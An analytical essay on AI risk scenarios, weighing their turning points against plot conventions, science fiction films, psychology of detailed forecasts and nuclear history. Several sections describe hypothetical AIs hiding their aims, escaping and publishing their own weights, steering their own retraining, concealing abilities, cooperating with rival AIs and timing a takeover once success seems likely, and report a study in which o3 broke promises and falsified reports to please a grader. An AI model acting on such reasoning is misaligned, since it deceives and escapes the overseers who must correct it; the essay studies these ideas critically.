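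*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the forces at work and two end states, without characters or dates. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while nearly all economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food. An overview like this explains causes better than a story does, but a reader can't tell from it what a given year would be like or whether the process has already begun.

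Critch prints a second version of the production web story with the deletions struck through and the additions in bold, so readers can see exactly how much changes while the ending stays the same. A single narrative could not make that point as well, although readers of the second version already know how it ends.

### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a race between three invented companies, OpenBrain and its close American rivals NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The story is dated by month and has about eight turning points, all during eight months of 2027.

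| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | NeuroMorph releases a model that causes four deaths in a hospital, and Congress tightens oversight | NeuroMorph's executives, then Congress |
| Early October | OpenBrain's Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies itself with DeepCent's AI | The two AI systems |
| October | A memo about Agent-4's misalignment reaches the press, and Elaris and NeuroMorph merge | A whistleblower and the two companies |
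| Late October | The United States shuts Agent-4 down | The President |
| Early November | Elaris gets most of OpenBrain's computing power | The President |
| November | Agent-4, which has escaped, publishes its own weights, and over a dozen countries start using it | Agent-4 and those governments |
| Early December | Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and the United States retaliates without escalating | Iran and the White House |
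| December | The leading AI systems make a deal, and governments sign a treaty to halt AI development | Three AI systems, the White House and other governments |

AIs influence even the decisions that humans make. Elaris's AI, Elara-3, persuades the White House not to ignore foreign threats, and DeepCent's AI steers Chinese experts towards trusting Agent-4.

Under the secret part of the deal, DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the rest for the United States and its allies. About 90% of the world's AI computing power shuts down for several months while factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that enforces the treaty. Humanity survives and spreads through the galaxies under an American-led world government, but permanently loses three-quarters of space.

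Adding rivals created more turning points and lowered the stakes of each. The December deal comes closest to being a decisive moment. If it failed, the misaligned systems would try to take over and there would be a world war. The scenario's author thought that outcome just as plausible, and wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. But shortly before the deal, the AI systems estimate only a 10% chance that a takeover would succeed, whereas a vote to continue in *AI 2027* leads almost certainly to extinction. The deal also needs several parties to agree, and must then last most of a year before Consensus-1 can enforce it.

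The rivalry matters partly because it pushes companies to sell their best models early. The hospital deaths and rising unemployment alarm the public months before the memo leaks, so the government reacts more firmly to the leak. Having more companies also makes the AI systems more varied. If each company has a 30% chance of building an aligned system, the chance of getting at least one is 30% with one company and 66% with three independent companies, but the chance of at least one misaligned system rises from 70% to 97%. Real companies use similar methods, so their results would be less independent. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, so competition alone doesn't explain the better ending.

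### Does competition last?

A world of many rivals may be a stage on the way to a world with one winner. The January scenario itself moves in that direction, since the three American companies have become one dominant company by November, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and could not tell whether this reflected reality or a lack of imagination.

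Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in his group's role-playing exercises. He suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and won outright, or that there might have been a third world war, either of which would leave fewer powers.

But an unstable arrangement can last long enough to matter. If there were a 10% chance each year that one actor gained control, competition would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years, and much of what happened in those years would affect who eventually won. Critch argues that competition also favours whoever produces fastest, so it would affect what kind of actor won. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that decentralised futures deserve more study, without insisting that they are more likely or better. How close real laboratories stay to one another in capability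 will be better evidence on this question than any of these arguments.

### What a reader could do

Readers of a scenario about a production web or a shrinking tax base don't learn whom to persuade, as they would if the outcome depended on a committee vote. This may be one reason why such futures are less popular as stories. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that readers find a scenario more pressing than an abstract argument and more compelling to read to the end.

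Critch argues that people can change the conditions actors face instead of the decision-maker. They can reduce the pressure to compete, or set up ways for companies to cooperate that each can check. He adds that a process driven by many actors need not be harmful, and supports a proposal for companies to compete at designing better regulation, a process that would keep working whichever companies took part. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to limit how much influence AI gains and strengthen human control.

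These proposals give people many opportunities to act, an advantage over a plan that depends on one meeting going well. They also make it easy to delay, because no particular year is obviously the last chance. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. An official could start by tracking the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, but no one knows how far it would have to fall before voters began to lose their influence.

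## The view that the turning point comes from storytelling and science fiction

Some readers of AI scenarios suspect that the famous plots come more from the way people tell stories than from what their writers believe about AI, since a committee vote is easier to turn into a story than a shrinking tax base. On this view, even a writer who expected machines to take fifty years to overtake people would include a crisis, because a story needs an event that changes its direction.

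Two scenarios by the AI Futures Project fit this view. Takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year, while in *AI 2040* governments hold back development for a decade, yet the outcome of both depends on an American decision in the late 2020s. But the same group wrote both, so the similarity may only reflect its interest in American policy.

### What a plot needs

Aristotle described the device in the *Poetics*, in the fourth century BC. In a reversal, events turn out the opposite of what someone intended, and they should do so because of what came before. In his example, *Oedipus the King*, a messenger tries to calm the king's fear of marrying his mother by telling him that the couple who raised him were not his parents. This helps Oedipus discover that he has already married her. Aristotle thought a reversal works best together with a recognition, in which someone learns what they did not know.

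*AI 2027* has both. The leaked memo about Agent-4 is the recognition. If the committee then votes to continue, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 to stay ahead of China, and so loses control to Agent-4.

Aristotle also saw why a story without a single turning point is hard to write. A historian has to report what happened in a period, however loosely connected the events are. Aristotle noted that the Greeks fought the Persians at Salamis and the Carthaginians in Sicily at about the same time, but the two battles did not lead to a common result. A scenario with a dozen companies and as many governments is hard to write for the same reason.

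The literary critic Frank Kermode connected plots with endings in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967). We say that a clock goes "tick-tock", although the two sounds are the same. Hearing the "tock" as an ending gives the interval before it a shape, while the equally long interval before the next "tick" seems empty. Kermode thought people do something similar with history. They live in the middle of it and can't see how it ends, so they imagine an ending and give particular moments meaning in relation to it. This is easy to do in a scenario that runs all the way to extinction or a world government. A writer who knows the ending can look back for the day that led to it, though people living through that day might see one meeting among many.

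A single protagonist also makes a story easier to follow, although Aristotle warned that one hero doesn't guarantee a unified plot, since many unrelated things happen to one person. Three companies have only three relationships between them for a reader to track, while ten have 45. Treating many copies of an AI as one character simplifies the story in the same way. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people at OpenBrain come to say "Agent-4 did this" when they mean the whole collective of copies.

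### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on the rule that two things together can never be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

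Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on forecasts are more directly relevant to scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. Tversky and Kahneman also asked similar questions about oil use and, with students, about a flood. The table gives the geometric means of the answers.

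| Event | Event alone | Event with an added cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption (cause: a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The analysts rated the diplomatic break more than three times as likely when it came with an invasion. The invasion makes the break easier to understand, but it also excludes every case in which the break happens without one. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this effect helps to explain why people find scenarios appealing. Similarly, "a leaked memo leads to a close vote, after which an American company loses control of its AI" may sound likelier than "an American company loses control of its AI", although the longer version can't be more likely.

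People make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Readers of a scenario could do the same by picturing 100 possible futures and counting those that contain the vote.

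These results explain readers' belief in detailed stories better than they explain writers' choice of plots. But a writer who wants readers to believe a story has a reason to leave out events that are realistic but strange. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of messy details that would strain belief in a book, and on the website of If Anyone Builds It they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Aristotle similarly advised poets to choose an impossible event that seems likely over a possible one that nobody would believe.

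### Films as evidence

Yudkowsky himself wrote one of the best-known warnings against generalising from fictional evidence, in a 2007 blog post. He complained that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were past cases to learn from. The films still anchor people's judgement, even though everyone knows they are fiction. A screenwriter picks one outcome from an enormous number, for reasons that have little to do with its probability, so the choice is almost no evidence of what will happen.

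The warning also applies to someone who dismisses the danger of AI because killer robots are silly, since that person is reasoning from a film too. It applies as well to Yudkowsky's later story about Sable. He and Soares reply that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book and that the story only illustrates them. Their reply suggests that a scenario sharing a feature with science fiction can fairly be judged by whether the writer gives a reason for the feature that would still hold if nobody had made the film.

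### The machine that wakes up

The needs of a plot can explain why a scenario has a turning point, but not why it so often involves a machine that changes its nature inside a laboratory, since a war or an election would serve the plot just as well. Science fiction is the obvious place to look for an explanation of the machine's role.

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authority that runs a penal colony on the Moon keeps adding hardware to its main computer. When the computer has more than one and a half times as many components as a human brain has neurons, it wakes up. A technician discovers this and names the computer Mike. Mike likes jokes, makes friends with the technician and helps to lead the colonists' revolution.

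In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off from interference. Soon after starting up, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. The computers then merge and announce that they will end war by ruling the world, which is a way of doing Colossus's job that its makers didn't foresee.

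In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the defence network Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a geometric rate, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then attacks Russia so that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies in the United States.

The motif combines a moment when the machine changes in kind, a unified self that begins at that moment, and immediate hostility. Of Skynet, Mike and Colossus, only Skynet has all three. Mike is friendly, and Colossus turns on people because of its instructions. Even Skynet improves for 25 days before the minute given for its change, so its story describes gradual improvement with one moment singled out.

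### How Agent-4 gets its goals

*AI 2027* describes in detail how an AI could develop goals its makers did not intend. The scenario starts with ordinary training, in which a company trains a model to predict text and so teaches it to imitate many kinds of author. The company then successfully trains the model to play one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 intensively on difficult tasks, which slowly distorts its character. Training can reward honesty only where answers can be verified, so elsewhere it rewards whatever looks good. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures, and its idea of honesty loosens until convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying. It also learns that collecting information and resources usually helps with a task. At first it pursues these aims to be a better assistant. But reasoning from the aims back to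 their purpose takes effort, so Agent-3 gradually stops doing it and ends up pursuing the aims for their own sake.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more of the same training. It acquires many drives, such as writing working code and gaining knowledge and power. Individual copies don't mind when OpenBrain shuts them down, since this happens all the time in their work. But the collective tries to preserve itself and expand, as organisations do, because that helps with everything else it wants.

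In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4's drives become one goal only when it has to design its successor. Agent-4 then faces a version of its makers' problem, because to build an Agent-5 that shares its values, it must work out which of its preferences are real goals and which are only urges. It postpones most of that question and builds Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to rewrite much of its tangled network as readable code. The resulting Agent-5 acts with a focus that Agent-4 lacked.

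Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the team worked out this sequence, from flattery through misaligned drives to deliberate deception, at a whiteboard. They wanted a specific goal and chose one that AI systems might plausibly adopt after reflecting on conflicting drives. Lifland remembered giving that goal perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. When the team began, its median view was that alignment would fail, and he said he was generally confused about how likely failure was.

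*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out the kinds of goal an AI like Agent-3 might have. The table shows how likely three members of the team thought each kind was to feature prominently. The figures add up to more than 100% because several kinds can coexist.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
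| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting a high score in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Goals that went along with high scores, including knowledge and power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The three gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten for how likely such an AI was to seek high scores. They agreed most strongly that it would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a charitable mission that follows the mission when it is unambiguous and otherwise maximises profit. Such an AI is very different from a machine that wakes up with settled goals. In the scenario, it develops a unified self only through further training and deliberate redesign.

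### Sable's sixteen hours

The change in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is much more concentrated. The quotations in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide by AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, show how carefully Yudkowsky and Soares specify that change.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic has built a model, Sable, with three unusual features. It has long-term memory and can learn from experience. It talks in English but mostly reasons in vectors, each a list of 16,384 numbers. It also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, so Galvanic runs it on 200,000 AI chips for sixteen hours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to 200,000 brains that share their memories. Galvanic gives Sable a large set of problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved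 problem in mathematics.

Each GPU produces 100 vectors a second, so the run produces 100 × 200,000 × 57,600 vectors, or about 1.15 trillion. If a vector were worth only one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion words.

Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen clever methods that it validated on earlier models. During the run, Sable thinks so much about how to think that it starts to reason with new concepts, much as scientists use concepts that other people don't. The method that should have raised an alarm does not detect these thoughts.

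Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it the next day on the answers it gives. It repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, so that the training will strengthen them in its future copies. It solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because a proof would attract too much attention.

The rest of the story is slower than this opening suggests. When Galvanic makes a smaller version, Sable-mini, copies of Sable break into the company's systems and replace Sable-mini's weights with ones they prefer. Sable builds a specialised biomedical system, and a pandemic follows in several waves. A reader commenting on *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, notes that on page 135 Sable decides against improving itself rapidly because it has not solved its own alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's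 expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible path. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped most of the middle of the story.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, commented on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review. Collier withdrew an earlier, more extreme formulation but maintained that the scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares include some continuity, since they mention in their story that AI models were already having thoughts about avoiding retraining in 2024. Sable differs from those models because it carries out such thoughts successfully and its makers don't notice.

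### Which parts survive

| Ingredient | Skynet | *AI 2027* | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moment of change | One minute | Several months of training and redesign | One sixteen-hour run |
| A unified self | From that minute | A collective with mixed drives, then Agent-5 | One mind across 200,000 chips |
| Immediate hostility | Yes | No, it hides its aims and kills people in 2030 | No, it hides its abilities |

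*AI 2027* mostly does without a single moment when the AI changes. The committee vote is a decisive moment for people, but nothing happens to Agent-4 that day. Its goals had formed during months of training, and the AI Futures Project describes a cause for each step. Yudkowsky and Soares keep such a moment in their Sable story, though it lasts a working day instead of a minute. They also give it a cause, but they simply stipulate that Galvanic combines memory, a new form of reasoning and a new way of using many chips in one model, and uses them all at full scale on the same day.

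AI in Context incidentally tested how much of this the plot requires in its video. To fit the story into 40 minutes and bring it closer to current AI, it removed the reasoning in vectors and the single mind. Its Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and adjusts its own weights instead of subtly influencing Galvanic's next round of training. The plot still works, and AI in Context concludes that a risky scenario need not depend on major breakthroughs in design. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that their ending needs a special kind of mind. It also suggests that they included the single mind partly because it makes a vivid character.

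In both scenarios, the AI is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects, and it needs them to keep trusting it until it no longer depends on them. This is a serious argument that writers on AI risk developed separately from the films. But hidden intentions are also useful to a storyteller, because the reader knows what the characters don't. They also make the story harder to test, since it is consistent with both good and bad behavior by the AI.

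Fiction might also influence AI directly. Kokotajlo raises the possibility that AI systems will take their goals from science fiction and other common ideas about how AI behaves, because they learn from texts that contain them. He cites an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking, meaning cheating to get a high score, made the model more likely to cheat. He adds that this could matter for powerful AI only if later training does not erase the effect, which nobody yet knows. If the effect lasts, a scenario's resemblance to a film would no longer be a reason to doubt it. But the influence of films would only make AI more likely to be hostile, and would not show whether it would become hostile in a single moment.

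### Thresholds in training

A defender of the sudden change can reply that neural networks do change suddenly. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small network to do division in a form of arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as clock arithmetic wraps round at 12. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network gave almost perfect answers on the examples it had seen. On examples it had not seen, it showed little sign of progress until about 100,000 steps, then improved until its answers were nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

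But a sudden change in behaviour may come from a gradual one inside. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a similar network had learned to do addition. They found that its method had developed steadily while its answers to new examples were still poor. The jump came at the end, when the network discarded what it had memorised. Someone who saw only the answers would have reported an awakening, even though inspecting the network would have shown that the jump was coming.

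An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly without any change in its goals. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It does better by attempting a takeover once its chance of success exceeds 60%. If that chance starts at 30% and rises by five percentage points a month, the AI cooperates for six months and turns against its makers in the seventh. This resembles the reasoning in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027 but waits because people might still be able to switch it off. Crossing such a threshold would matter a great deal to people, even though only the AI's circumstances would have changed.

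The best direct evidence on how a large model's motives change comes from a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The aim was to learn whether a model behaves well because it wants what its users and developers want, or because it wants to please the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two motives are hard to tell apart because they usually call for the same behaviour.

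Højmark and colleagues made the grader's preferences conflict with users' preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code the way its documents said the grader preferred, the model was giving more weight to the grader than to users. The documents never described AI systems acting on these preferences, because the model might then simply have imitated those systems, which is also the worry about science fiction.

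When tested on three models trained to please a known party, the method identified the right party each time in short coding tasks. Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late in the run. When the documents put users, developers and a fictional European law in conflict, the preferences changed little.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

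| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, describes the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

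This looks much more like Agent-3 than like Skynet. The tendency built up during training as a side effect of rewarding good results, and it doesn't amount to a unified self. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in conversation. That matches the "different goals in different circumstances" that all three *AI 2027* forecasters considered likely.

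The study doesn't rule out sudden changes, however. The honesty test compares only an early and a late version, so it can't show whether the change between them was gradual or sudden. The coding result combines 14 tests, and Højmark and colleagues report that the trend was stronger in some than in others. If the model had switched abruptly on each test at a different time, the average would still have risen in small steps. To tell the difference, researchers would have to repeat one test on many closely spaced versions of the same model. They would also need to do this with models that had been through safety training, because companies release those.

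## Nuclear history as a model for AI turning points

Films are poor evidence about AI, but writers who expect a decisive moment can also point to real events. Between 1933 and 1962, physicists learned how to release nuclear energy, the United States secretly built a bomb, and Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could have ended in nuclear war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history.

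The table pairs six nuclear events with their closest parallels in AI scenarios and arguments. Aschenbrenner draws the comparison himself, but some of the other resemblances may be accidental.

| Event | Part it could play in a plot | Closest AI parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard's idea of a chain reaction (1933) | An insight that experts had dismissed | One key idea that takes AI past human level |
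| Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor (1942) | A threshold beyond which a process sustains itself | The start of an intelligence explosion |
| The Manhattan Project (1942–46) | A secret national crash programme | The government project in *Situational Awareness* |
| The Trinity test (July 1945) | An experiment that might itself be a catastrophe | Sable's sixteen-hour run |
| The Baruch Plan (1946) | An offer to put the technology under international control | The treaty in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
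| The Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) | A few people deciding for everyone under pressure | The committee vote in *AI 2027* |

Officials also draw on this history. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The historian Adam Tooze writes in a Chinese-language column for Caixin, *No, the AI race is not a modern Manhattan Project* (2026), that the White House has linked its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

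Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the closest parallel to AI may be the early Cold War, when a range of new technologies changed how governments thought about security. Neither comparison implies a decisive moment, since Amodei's is about who gets the weapon and OpenAI's is with a period of years.

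### An idea and a threshold

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the chain reaction. If an atom releases more than one neutron when a neutron splits it, the number of splitting atoms can keep multiplying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tells this story and argues that AI is now at a similar stage.

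But Szilard didn't know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the answer in Berlin in December 1938, when they split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained what had happened. Journals published the results early in 1939, and physicists in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks. Irène Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had come close to the same discovery, so someone else would probably have discovered fission soon if Hahn and Strassmann had missed it.

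Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their later findings secret. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, judged that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The same discovery allowed Britain, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States to begin research on a bomb, and it gave none of them a lead.

Chicago Pile-1 is a better model of sudden change. Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago, and on 2 December 1942 the pile produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Whether such a reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 1,000 generations, a reaction shrinks to 0.004% of its original size if *k* is 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold if *k* is 1.01. Yudkowsky used the pile in his 2008 debate with Hanson to show how a small,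 steady change in a cause can have an abrupt effect.

The number *r* in Davidson and Houlden's model of AI progress works in much the same way, since progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. However, Fermi's team could measure how close the pile was to critical by counting neutrons as it grew, so they knew in advance roughly which layer would get it there. The first run produced about half a watt, and Fermi stopped it after a few minutes by pushing the control rods back in. Nobody can measure *r* for AI that precisely, and nobody knows whether companies could stop an intelligence explosion so easily.

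### A government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030. The government could work with the laboratories as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without nationalising them.

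Aschenbrenner argues that AGI will be "more like nukes than the internet". He thinks no startup could protect its models from Chinese spies, and no elected government would leave a chief executive in command of a weapon that could overthrow it. He also expects safety decisions to resemble wartime ones. For example, officials might have to choose whether to delay a training run for three months because the test results are ambiguous, or continue because China has stolen the previous model.

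He describes his main claim as a forecast, although he also calls the project the only sane option. He expects it to begin like the American response to Covid-19, when officials played down the danger until March 2020 and then shut the country down within weeks. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted, and the government set up a committee. Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. A British report concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored it for months. The full effort began in December 1941.

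This history has no single moment when the government recognized the importance of nuclear weapons. It also shows that governments take charge of a technology when they think it will decide a war. The American AI laboratories are still private companies at the end of 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay popularized the idea. The report supports closer government involvement and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

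*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies did not need a Manhattan Project. If AI is used in thousands of products, as electricity is, a government can keep its weapons secret without controlling every AI supplier. Aschenbrenner notes that even in the Second World War, the United States spent more on the B-29 bomber than on the atomic bomb, and Boeing built the B-29 in partnership with the military.

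The Trinity test is the closest nuclear parallel to the single go-or-stop decision in AI scenarios. Some of the scientists had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, which is up to 33,000 times Compton's limit. No calculation like the physicists' can show what a superintelligence would do.

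### Four years of monopoly

After Trinity the United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This monopoly is the nearest thing in history to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, but it did not bring lasting dominance. While the monopoly lasted, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

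One reason was that the United States had few bombs during its monopoly. Declassified government figures put its stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945 and about 170 at the end of 1949. The stockpile passed 25,000 in 1962 and peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. Another reason was that the Soviet Union could learn from spies inside the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this espionage that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI projects close behind the leader. Ord therefore rejects plans that put off safety research until just before AI becomes powerful, because the leader would have hardly any time for it.

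Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that copying an AI is much easier than building more bombs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 running soon after building it, whereas the United States needed four years to accumulate 170 weapons. A short monopoly on AI could therefore be worth more than a longer one on the bomb, but only if the leader was willing to use it. The American government was unwilling to use its monopoly between 1945 and 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, but no president ordered them.

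### From international control to sabotage

Some American officials tried to give up the American nuclear monopoly. In 1946 the United States offered the United Nations the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. According to the historical work that Hatz reviews, 1944 to 1951 was a rare period when governments took such radical proposals seriously, which makes it a critical juncture in the terms used here. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority and rejected it, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls worked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, succeeded only after the two superpowers could destroy each other.

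*AI 2040: Plan A* could face the same problem, because it also needs the country that is behind to accept a deal. To avoid this, it would give both governments the same powers from the start. But they would have to agree before either has seen superintelligence, whereas governments discussed the Baruch Plan after Hiroshima.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They reject an AI Manhattan Project because a huge compound in the desert would be visible to satellites, and China would not wait for the United States to finish. They instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

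MAIM works through threats that grow more severe. A government first spies on a rival's AI project. If the project seems likely to produce a monopoly or an uncontrollable system, insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power and cooling, then strikes on the data centre, and finally threats against other targets. Because every government expects these responses, all should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to keep it stable by stating in advance what would provoke each response, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. Moving data centres underground would not be an easy way to avoid attack, because building them could take three to five times as long.

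Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM partly to prevent a decisive moment. They write that there may be only one chance to get an intelligence explosion right, and they hope that fear of sabotage will postpone it. They also describe a gradual loss of control, but MAIM would do little about that because there is no project to attack.

Under nuclear deterrence, governments threaten to retaliate for an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM would require a government to attack first, in response to a training run whose purpose may be unclear. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of noticing a secret project in time and an 80% chance of then disabling it. The project would still succeed 36% of the time, and a leader who expected lasting dominance might accept those odds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on both sides being able to see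 and sabotage each other's work. The paper cites Allied raids on the German nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's as precedents, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The United States also considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten with, which would be dangerously unstable.

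### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and invasion, and announced it on 22 October. Five days later American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. It was one of four Soviet submarines in the area that each carried a nuclear torpedo.

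In the popular version of what followed, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to launch, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saved the world by refusing. This version describes a 2–1 committee vote, much like the one in *AI 2027*.

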